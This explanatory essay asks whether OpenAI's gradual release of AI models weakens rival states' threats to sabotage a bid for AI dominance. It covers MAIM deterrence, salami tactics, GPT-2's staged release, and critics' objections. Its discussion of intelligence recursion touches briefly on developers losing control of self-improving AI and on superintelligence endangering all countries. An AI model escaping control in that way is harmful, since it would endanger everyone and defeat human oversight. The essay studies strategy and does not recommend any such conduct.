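# Gradual AI Releases and the Credibility of Rival States' Threats

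## What is the claim that gradual AI releases weaken rivals' threats?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence tend to release it to the public in steps. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, calls this practice *iterative deployment*. It releases successively more capable systems so that its developers can learn from their use and society has time to adapt, because, it says, people and institutions cope better with a gradual transition than with a sudden one. GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which came out between 2020 and 2022, are an early example. The best systems in such a series are *frontier models*, models at or near the highest general capability of their time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it.

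Foreign governments watch the same releases, and they may adjust too. Suppose a state has warned, openly or by implication, that it would not let a competitor gain an unbeatable lead through AI. The claim is that a long run of small, harmless releases gets that state used to each advance, so its warning has lost much of its force by the time a decisive advance arrives. If so, OpenAI's policy of releasing AI gradually to prepare society would have a strategic side effect that its explanation of the policy does not mention.

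### The strategic terms

Researchers call the unbeatable lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Nuclear submarines, for example, deter because they are hard to detect, as a paper on international security from OpenAI points out, so a state whose AI could find all of an enemy's submarines would have removed one of the main obstacles to dominance. It is doubtful that AI could ever provide everything such an advantage requires. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses that the leading state would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which is a very demanding technical condition. The paper adds that fear of such an advantage may matter even if the advantage is impossible. A government that believes a rival is about to gain one may turn to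 *preventive action*, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion to stop the rival from becoming stronger.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal on that fear. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

MAIM is a form of *deterrence*, which means discouraging an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. David Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that favours halting the race to superhuman AI. The United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion with the prospect of military intervention and severe economic damage. The start of a large-scale attack is the *red line*, a stated or understood limit whose crossing should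 bring a response. Washington has deliberately left this red line partly unstated.

Deterrence works only if the target finds the threat *credible*, meaning it believes that the threatener can carry it out and would. The economist Thomas Schelling describes a threat that fails this test in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The captain could kill him, but the captive doesn't believe he would, because both know that a dead man cannot reveal the hiding place. The captive says nothing, and the captain puts the knife away.

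Schelling also gives the standard illustration of *salami tactics*, the method of reaching a large goal through steps each too small to justify a forceful response. A child who has been told not to go into the water sits on the bank and dips his feet in. He then stands up, wades, and wades a little deeper. Each step is not much worse than what his parents have just allowed, but soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

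### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the claim becomes a chain:

1. AI capability reaches the public in small steps.
2. Each step passes without disaster and without a forceful response from any rival.
3. The rival comes to treat such steps as normal.
4. Its threat to act against a decisive advance loses force.

A threat can lose force even while the rival's weapons and hackers remain as capable as ever. In an invented example, the leading state values a decisive lead at 40 units and expects to lose 100 units if it is sabotaged. The threat deters the leader as long as it thinks sabotage is more than 40 percent likely, because the expected loss is then greater than 40 units. If a series of unanswered steps lowers its estimate from 60 percent to 30, the threat no longer deters it, although sabotage would do as much damage as before.

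The threat's effect depends on the leader's estimate of whether the rival would act, and that estimate can be wrong. A rival may have grown so used to new models that it would never act, but its threat still works if the leader fears that it would. The reverse case is more dangerous. If the leader concludes from years of inaction that the rival has stopped caring, when the rival has only been waiting for something worth acting on, the two can end up in a confrontation that a credible threat would have prevented.

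The inference from step 2 to step 3 is also weaker than it looks. A government that did nothing about ChatGPT may have correctly judged that a chatbot did not endanger it. If so, its inaction is not evidence of how it would respond to a system that did endanger it.

Gradual progress can even favour the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superhuman AI, argues that if military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up through their own projects. If it became clear early on that one project would end in dominance, they would also have time to interfere. The dispute is over whether a rival uses this advance notice to prepare or gets used to what it sees.

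### Three mechanisms behind one claim

"Getting used to it" covers several different things, and a rival could suffer from one of them without the others.

*Habituation* is a weaker reaction to a stimulus because it has been repeated without harm. A rival that habituates to gradual AI releases notices them less. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* calls the social version "frog boiling", in which people miss an event or its implications because the change is gradual. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a related account. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. In this account, the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject is then hard to raise again even though the technology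 has improved. Companies and governments get used to ignoring mild signs that a red line is being crossed, and keep ignoring them as they become stronger. This argument concerns warning signs from AI systems, not one state's threats against another, and it is based on a handful of episodes. Repetition can also cause *sensitisation*, in which each new exposure makes the reaction stronger.

Salami tactics can work even when the rival is paying close attention. Its analysts may follow every model and warn their leaders about each one, yet the leaders may never find a step worth acting on. Attacking a competitor's data centres risks war however small the latest advance is, while stopping any single small advance gains little. So the leaders wait, and face the same unfavourable trade-off at the next step. They may also be unable to tell when the decisive step has come. Modern War Institute's *An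 Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that neither side would be able to tell exactly when superhuman AI had arrived, and that recognition would come late and in stages.

Loss of reputation changes what the leading state believes about its rival. The rival may be alert and may sincerely intend to act at the decisive moment, but the leading state has watched it let earlier steps pass and has concluded that it won't act. This reasoning is common in foreign-policy debates. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites critics who held that America's failure to bomb Syria emboldened Russia to invade Ukraine. Scholars disagree on whether states judge each other this way. One body of work holds that states do not form reputations for resolve, or willingness to risk war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply in *Revisiting Reputation* that this conclusion is theoretically weak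 and that its proponents' evidence does not support it.

Inaction damages a state's reputation only if others expected it to act. Schelling makes this point about the Berlin Wall. The United States had enough of a commitment in East Berlin for people to think it might respond, and its failure to respond did it some harm. The wall would have been less of an embarrassment if nobody had expected a response. This narrows the mechanism considerably when applied to AI. A government that has never threatened to stop ordinary commercial models breaks no promise by allowing one to be released. Its reputation suffers only if it drew a line, or let others believe it had, and then did nothing when a developer crossed it.

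These differences affect what would count as evidence. Studies of attention are relevant to habituation but not to the salami problem, which can trap even a rival that notices every release. A record of ignored red lines is relevant to reputation. The absence of government attacks on data centres fits all three mechanisms equally well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that no release so far has seemed serious enough to justify a war.

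### Release, development and intent

A government that feared a decisive advantage would direct its threat at AI development, including data centres, the training of new models, and above all *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) refers throughout to sabotaging projects and does not discuss product launches. This focus makes sense because a company can train a model and use it internally for months before releasing anything, or release only a weaker version. The company, and perhaps its government, can use any strategic power the model confers before the public sees it, so release mainly changes what a rival sees.

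The claim about release therefore depends on the extra assumption that foreign leaders judge the danger at least partly by public products, which they may not do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney expects China to track American projects closely through espionage, helped by weak security at the companies. A government with such sources would learn of advances well before their release, so the pace of public launches would matter less to it. MIRI, however, emphasises how difficult it is to judge a foreign laboratory's progress from a distance. The harder that is, the more tempting it is to estimate that progress from the models on the market.

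A fair test would compare two worlds in which AI develops at the same speed. In one, developers release a slightly better model every few months. In the other, they release nothing for three years and then release everything at once. If rivals would be just as relaxed in the second world, they are relaxed mainly because AI progress itself is gradual, not because of release policy.

The four-step chain could operate without anyone planning to lull a rival, so gradual release differs somewhat from salami tactics in the strict sense. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines the term as a deliberate policy in which a state in a lasting rivalry repeatedly changes the status quo without its adversary's consent, keeping each change small enough to avoid major retaliation. China's patrols and construction projects around the Spratly Islands are an example.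 A company that releases a better model to win customers is not following such a policy, even if the effect on a foreign government turns out to be similar.

How the rival interprets the steps still matters a great deal. The same article notes that a series of small gains can make an adversary more sensitive to what looks like a pattern of aggression. A foreign government may see such a pattern where none exists, because it may not regard a company and its home state as separate actors. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Such a government could mistake a run of commercial releases for a state campaign and become more watchful with each one.

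### Who has argued which part

The application of salami tactics to AI comes from the debate over MAIM. Abecassis argued in April 2025 that the help AI models give to AI researchers grows smoothly, so it is difficult to establish that anyone has crossed a red line around automated research. Delaney describes a more deliberate version, in which the United States might expand its computing capacity and training runs slowly so that China never faces a clear break that would prompt it to intervene. He lists this as one consideration among many, gives counterarguments, and still puts the chance that China would act at about 60 percent if it expected an American breakthrough to disempower it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, makes the related point that AI development, unlike nuclear weapons, has unclear red lines and limited visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics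 that a threat can deter without a precise line.

All of this concerns the development of AI, and no author appears to have applied salami tactics to the public release of models or argued that OpenAI's policy of gradual release weakens rival states' threats. The chain of reasoning above combines the salami arguments about development with separate observations about how people react to repeated exposure, and adds an assumption about what foreign governments infer from public products. The authors did not make these connections, so their authority does not support them.

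The closest argument about release itself concerns a domestic audience. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that once everybody had tried ChatGPT, later models that could reason through hard problems seemed only marginally impressive to people without the expertise to see the difference. The post raises the concern that lacklustre launches will reassure policymakers too much, and one remedy it proposes is to continue iterative deployment.

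## Why do developers release AI in steps?

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment grew out of its handling of GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Its full version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment.

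### The staged release of GPT-2

In May 2019 OpenAI used the name *staged release* for publishing a family of models gradually, so that people have time to assess the models, discuss what they mean for society and examine the effects of each stage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The smallest had 124 million parameters, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

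OpenAI did learn about GPT-2 between releases. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by the model, and 72 percent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist might. Programs for detecting machine-written text had accuracy in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent. In August 2019, it said that such results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

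Holding a model back gains time only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Some laboratories, including Hugging Face, had also adopted staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but 12 days later somebody leaked the model's *weights*, the file of learned parameters that lets anyone run it.

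OpenAI had built the largest GPT-2 model before the first stage of its release and had described it publicly, so a foreign government that read the announcement knew about the whole advance on the first day. The later stages only gave it better access. In iterative deployment, by contrast, developers release successive generations of models over time, so each release can reveal a further advance.

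### From one model to a general policy

OpenAI set out the general policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, which OpenAI defines there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company hoped that experience with each system would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. It conceded that the harms of deployment might one day outweigh the benefits, for example if deployment sped up an unsafe race, in which case it would significantly change its plans. It also expected the last stages of the transition to AGI to go quickly, even if the first ones were slow.

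Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the aim more informally in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said OpenAI could have built in secret until it reached GPT-5, but it had chosen to talk about GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 along the way. The goal was "not to have shock updates to the world." Fridman had just said that progress looked to him like a series of leaps. It felt continuous to Altman, but he took the remark as a sign that OpenAI was somehow falling short of its goal and should perhaps release in finer steps.

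Two years later Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. He also extended the idea, arguing that society should contend with each level of AI capability before the next and use the time to build defences, such as countermeasures that work against any new pathogen and AI-assisted repair of the software that critical infrastructure depends on.

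### The dispute over what GPT-2 taught

Altman also wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 had obviously been misplaced. OpenAI had made a stronger version of this claim a year earlier, and a former employee publicly objected to it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. In the first, it arrives in one sudden jump, and developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems more cautiously than seems necessary. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way, but had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this second view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

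Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that the company was rewriting its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In his view, the launch already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of the caution rested on the idea that AGI would come suddenly.

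The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI justified its decision by the risk of misuse and the need for norms about publishing AI research, and it did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The documents also give the company's version some support. OpenAI presented the release partly as practice for later models, because it expected the problems of large models to grow. But that reason fits gradual progress at least as well as a sudden arrival of AGI.

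Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If OpenAI treats past caution as a mistake, he argued, anyone who wants to delay a model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping." He was writing about decisions inside OpenAI and did not mention foreign governments, but a government considering sabotage faces a similar difficulty when a rival uses salami tactics.

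### What continuity means

Releasing AI in steps teaches developers something only if today's system resembles tomorrow's closely enough. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has defined this assumption more exactly than OpenAI has. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They infer that the laboratory can test its safety methods on real systems as capabilities improve, and plan for the next few increases in scale while leaving much more powerful systems for later.

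The assumption does not limit how fast AI can progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, producing more and better AI systems that automate still more research. Progress could then be both continuous and extremely fast.

Suppose capability rises by one unit whenever the inputs double, and a company releases a model once a year. If the inputs double every year, each release is one unit better than the last. If automated research makes them double every month, each yearly release is twelve units better. The company would then have to release a model every month to keep the steps between public releases as small as before.

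Progress that is gradual for a developer can still be abrupt for everyone else. The developer can study every intermediate system if it takes the time. A parliament or a foreign ministry needs months to understand a new situation and agree on a response, and continuity in DeepMind's sense doesn't guarantee those months. OpenAI's concession about fast final stages is important for this reason. Altman told Fridman that he would most like AGI to begin soon and then advance slowly, but a release policy alone can't make that happen.

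### What the steps are supposed to achieve

The most practical benefit OpenAI claims is learning from use. Customers run into failures and abuses that no laboratory test anticipated, and the company uses what it learns in its next safeguards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best case for this when he told the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever in an interview that he could not think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and the Linux operating system has bugs that are harder to find, because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them.

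The analogy works best where failures are survivable and each version is much like the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment suits very frequent releases with minor changes between them, but he doubted OpenAI's changes would be that small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it may limit some future systems to trusted users, or keep an AI private and release only the tools it has developed.

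Releasing AI in steps also gives institutions time to prepare. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said it wanted people, policymakers and institutions to have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Altman added in 2024 that the strategy gets the world to take AGI seriously and consider how to govern it before having to decide in a rush. This works only if officials use the time, since a release gives them something concrete to examine but doesn't oblige them to draft a law.

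OpenAI also hopes that people will make collective choices while the stakes are relatively low. These include what AI systems should be allowed to do, how to combat bias and how to deal with lost jobs. OpenAI argues that nobody can settle these questions in advance, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far. It thinks people should decide what they want after living with weaker systems.

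Developers can learn from how people use AI without outsiders getting used to it. The benefits to institutions and to public choice do depend on outsiders adjusting, which is the part of the policy closest to the effect that might weaken a rival's threat. But by adjustment OpenAI means that people pay more attention, understand more and write rules, which is the opposite of habituation. The same release could produce either result, and OpenAI says which one it hopes for but gives little evidence that it will happen.

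### Objections to the reasoning

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, argued that the case for gradual release does not support the speed at which OpenAI was working. A developer who wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. He allowed that OpenAI was gradualist in one sense, since it was not researching in secret for years and then releasing everything at once.

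Alexander had not asked OpenAI for a fuller defence, so he reconstructed three arguments that he thought it might have in mind. The first is that a responsible developer with a two-year lead over its rivals can use that lead only once, and will do more good by slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have more relevant systems to study. The second is that if developers find the easy software improvements now, later progress will depend on building giant computers, which is slow and hard to hide. The third is that a frightening but limited accident might provoke a serious international response, and it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

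He doubted all three. Competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so OpenAI could not save its lead for later. The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also depended on companies and governments behaving well at the critical moment, after years of companies putting speed first.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who commented on a draft of the 2023 statement at Altman's invitation, expected a sharp change that would have little to do with anyone's release policy. He argued that deploying weak systems would therefore neither make the change more gradual nor give developers more than one chance to get it right. He added that developers could learn from their existing systems in other ways, such as by studying how the models work inside. He also suspected that the argument for gradual release was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable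 work on more capable AI. OpenAI left its sentence about gradual transitions unchanged in the published version.

OpenAI has since answered part of this. Altman wrote in 2026 that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy and that it must also make its systems safe. He expected that AI developers would sometimes need to solve serious problems with governments and international agencies before going further. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that OpenAI relies on deployment alone, but it gives a sceptic like Soares no reason to expect the last steps to resemble the earlier ones. If they don't, a rival state used to commercial chatbots may be badly prepared for the decisive system, but the unfamiliarity may also shock it into action.

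### The commercial motive

A simpler explanation for frequent releases is that OpenAI sells AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that learning from today's products suits the company's commercial strategy. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave OpenAI an excuse to release systems without proper testing.

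Several former employees have described commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of superintelligent AI, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI never gave it the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment on the 2025 article.

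These accounts show which priorities won inside the company, but they are weaker evidence of why OpenAI released a given model on a given date. More direct evidence comes from Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, quoted in Willison (2025). Lightcap announced that OpenAI would release its first open language model since GPT-2. He said this was because startups and developers wanted models they could customise and run on their own machines. He did not mention society's readiness in that passage.

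The wish for revenue explains the GPT-2 release less well. OpenAI gave away the smaller versions, held back the best one, and said that findings from its research partners might change the schedule. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, since warning that a model is too dangerous to publish makes it sound impressive. Even so, in 2019 OpenAI delayed the model for months over a concern about society that its leaders now describe as excessive. A sincere belief in gradual release and a wish for revenue would usually lead to the same launch. The belief, but not the wish for revenue, would explain OpenAI holding back a finished and profitable model purely because institutions had not caught up with the last one.

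### The alternative of going straight to superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence originally planned a "straight shot" instead of iterative deployment. It would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to run the company, had co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, when Sutskever was asked in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* whether the plan still stood and answered "Maybe."

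He argued that the straight shot frees a company from market competition. Companies that sell products have to join what he called the rat race and make difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can concentrate on research until it is ready. But he also saw reasons to release AI earlier. Progress might take longer than he hoped, and he thought it was valuable to have the best AI out in the world, because watching an AI do something affects people far more than reading an interesting essay about what it will do.

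Sutskever had moved towards this second position over the previous year. He now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", because he thought even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful future systems will be. He hedged about whether this would change his company's plans. He also said that a straight shot would still include a gradual release, so the choice is about how capable the first public system should be.

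Patel's interview with Sutskever contains evidence for both sides of the argument about rival states. When Patel said how normal the rapid growth of AI felt, Sutskever replied that "we get used to things pretty fast." He was talking about huge investments that most people see only as figures in the news, and he expected people to feel the effects of AI strongly once it spread through the economy. He also predicted that as AI becomes more visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to do something about it. If he is right, releasing powerful systems will tend to alarm governments, including hostile ones.

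Patel attributed the case for letting the public get used to weaker systems to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic is a rival developer whose founders include Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. But Patel was paraphrasing in an interview question, which is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use continuity to justify their own testing programme, an argument that does not depend on the public getting used to anything. They also recommend staged deployment as one protection against AI mistakes.

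### Are rival states among those meant to adjust?

OpenAI has described in broad terms who needs time. It named "people, policymakers, and institutions" in 2023, Altman named the world and its institutions in his 2024 interview, and the statements of 2025 and 2026 named society. None of these texts names a rival state as one of those who need time.

When OpenAI mentions hostile governments, it treats them as a danger. In 2023 it warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and in 2025 that authoritarian regimes might pull ahead of democratic ones. Alexander also mentioned China when he reconstructed the racing argument, which was his guess about how people at AI companies reason. In that argument, a responsible developer wants to stay ahead of competitors, including China, but does not aim to lull China.

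Some of OpenAI's statements suggest that it was not trying to keep rival states calm. In 2019 it urged governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically. In 2023 it thought it important that "major world governments" have insight into training runs above a certain scale, and it did not limit this to friendly governments. A government with that insight would learn about a powerful system while it was still being developed, before any public release. A company that hoped to get ahead of its country's rivals unnoticed would have little reason to ask for this.

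Public statements are weak evidence about motives, because a company that wanted to dull foreign reactions would have good reason not to say so. A stronger reason to doubt a deliberate strategy is that safety learning, public adjustment and sales are together enough to explain the releases. OpenAI's words also don't rule out an effect on rivals. "Policymakers" and "the world" can include officials in Beijing, and a public release gives foreign governments time to adapt too.

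## What threat could a rival make, and what would make it credible?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the most detailed account of what a rival might threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025 to deter AI projects that could upset the balance of power by giving one state capabilities that others cannot match. A state would let its rival build better chatbots and coding tools, but would threaten to disable a project that looked like a bid for dominance.

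They expect states to make this threat because a passive state loses in both outcomes they consider. If the leader keeps control of a superhuman AI, it can dominate everyone else. If the leader loses control, the AI may endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it. Promises would not do much to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia, for example, would not be comforted by an American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes.

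A rival's possible responses form an escalation ladder. It could start with covert sabotage of a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader can back down at any rung, and the rival can see whether a mild measure works before it tries a harsher one.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAD a state waits until an enemy attacks and then retaliates, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival's project is complete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, shows why waiting is safer in the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of succeeding,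 D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. A first strike pays only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is negligible and the strike has an even chance of success, V must exceed D. If the chance is one in ten, V must exceed nine times D, so a state with a secure arsenal can wait. The model assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no such protection, because the winner dominates in every domain and the loser cannot retaliate. The model is about the decision to race, but the same assumption implies that a rival who intends to interfere must do so before the leader succeeds.

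### Why intelligence recursion is the example of a red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion by thousands of AIs, rather than research that people do with AI's help. In a post quoted in Abecassis's essay for MIRI, Hendrycks said a recursion would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it.

A recursion could also turn a small lead into a huge one. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States and saw this as a reason to doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead. In a hypothetical case, two countries each advance by one unit a month and the leader is six units ahead. If automation then makes the leader's research ten times faster, the leader will gain 60 units in the next six months and its rival six, so the lead will grow from six units to 60. A commenter who defended MAIM under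 their article argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap between nations, not from how capable AI is in itself. The commenter therefore counted stealing the leader's model, which narrows the gap, as a kind of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. They also think developers are more likely to lose control of an AI during a recursion, when people would supervise very little of the work. That risk would give even the leader's allies a reason to object.

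Abecassis thinks this red line comes too late. An AI that develops software by itself would be acceptable under MAIM, yet its owner might need very little time to use it for automated research and then for a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed this process, so both sides are forecasting, and a deterrent that works if the process takes a year may be useless if it takes two weeks.

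### The seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND. Abecassis does not discuss the public release of models, so the links to gradual release in the last column are inferences from his conditions.

| Condition | Abecassis's judgement of MAIM | Could gradual release affect it? |
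|---|---|---|
| The leader cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Weak, because general progress in AI also advances automated research | Hardly, since this depends on how developers build AI |
| The rival can monitor the red line | Weak, because even developers struggle to predict what their models will do | Yes, for better or worse |
| The rival can communicate the red line clearly | Weak, because MAIM's authors do not define it precisely | Yes |
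| The rival is believed capable of carrying out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project | No |
| The rival is believed willing to carry it out | Doubtful, especially for open attacks | Yes |
| The threatened cost exceeds the possible gain | Doubtful, because the leader may expect lasting dominance | Hardly |
| The leader responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because leaders may be cautious or may gamble | Hardly |

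Foreign analysts can test each public model, so they learn more from frequent releases than they would from years of silence. They may still misjudge what a company can do because, as Abecassis notes, developers can greatly extend a model's abilities after training, in ways they do not fully foresee. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to violations that it cannot detect without the inspections.

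A rival has more trouble communicating a threat when successive models differ only slightly, because a warning to go no further has to be tied to an event that both sides will recognise. This is the salami problem, but Hendrycks and Khoja think an ambiguous threat can still deter.

The claim about gradual release depends most on a rival's will to act. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable, and that MAIM requires these attitudes to change. Years of uneventful releases could entrench them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But MAD became thinkable only after two atomic bombings and the growth of large nuclear arsenals. The example shows that norms can change after a shock, but a rival that has seen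 only a series of mild product launches has had no such shock.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and says how likely he thinks each is to be true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that interferes. He adds that Russia may have more reason to interfere, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Delaney's first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He thinks this premise is about 70 percent likely to be true, partly because he expects Beijing to understand AI much better in the coming years. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.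 If they are wrong, an American breakthrough could take China by surprise.

The second premise is that China, expecting this, will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. He puts the probability at about 60 percent. China would have little reason to trust American promises to respect its sovereignty, because nobody could enforce them once the United States had a decisive advantage. China might not act, however, because it may fear retaliation or believe that it can stay close behind by copying or stealing American models.

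Delaney's last premise is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He also puts the probability of this at about 60 percent. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and China might agree to limit its own AI in return. However, Washington might think China is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

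Multiplying his three credences (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives a probability of about 25 percent that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much longer. He treats whether such a regime could last for years or decades as a separate question, which depends on whether each side can verify that the other is complying.

The figure is an awkward measure of deterrence because the second premise is true only if attacks delay American AI. If a Chinese threat worked so well that China never had to carry it out, that premise would be false.

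Delaney's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much gradual release could matter. If a long series of harmless releases reduced the second credence from 60 percent to 40, the result would fall from about 25 percent to about 17. If Beijing also learned more about what AI can do from those releases, the first credence might rise and offset some of that fall. Both changes are hypothetical and are not Delaney's estimates.

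### Doubts that would remain if AI arrived all at once

Many objections to MAIM are unrelated to the pace of AI. One is that the leading state could deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might therefore risk nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. The United States could strengthen this fear by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

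In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made similar objections within weeks of the proposal. Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

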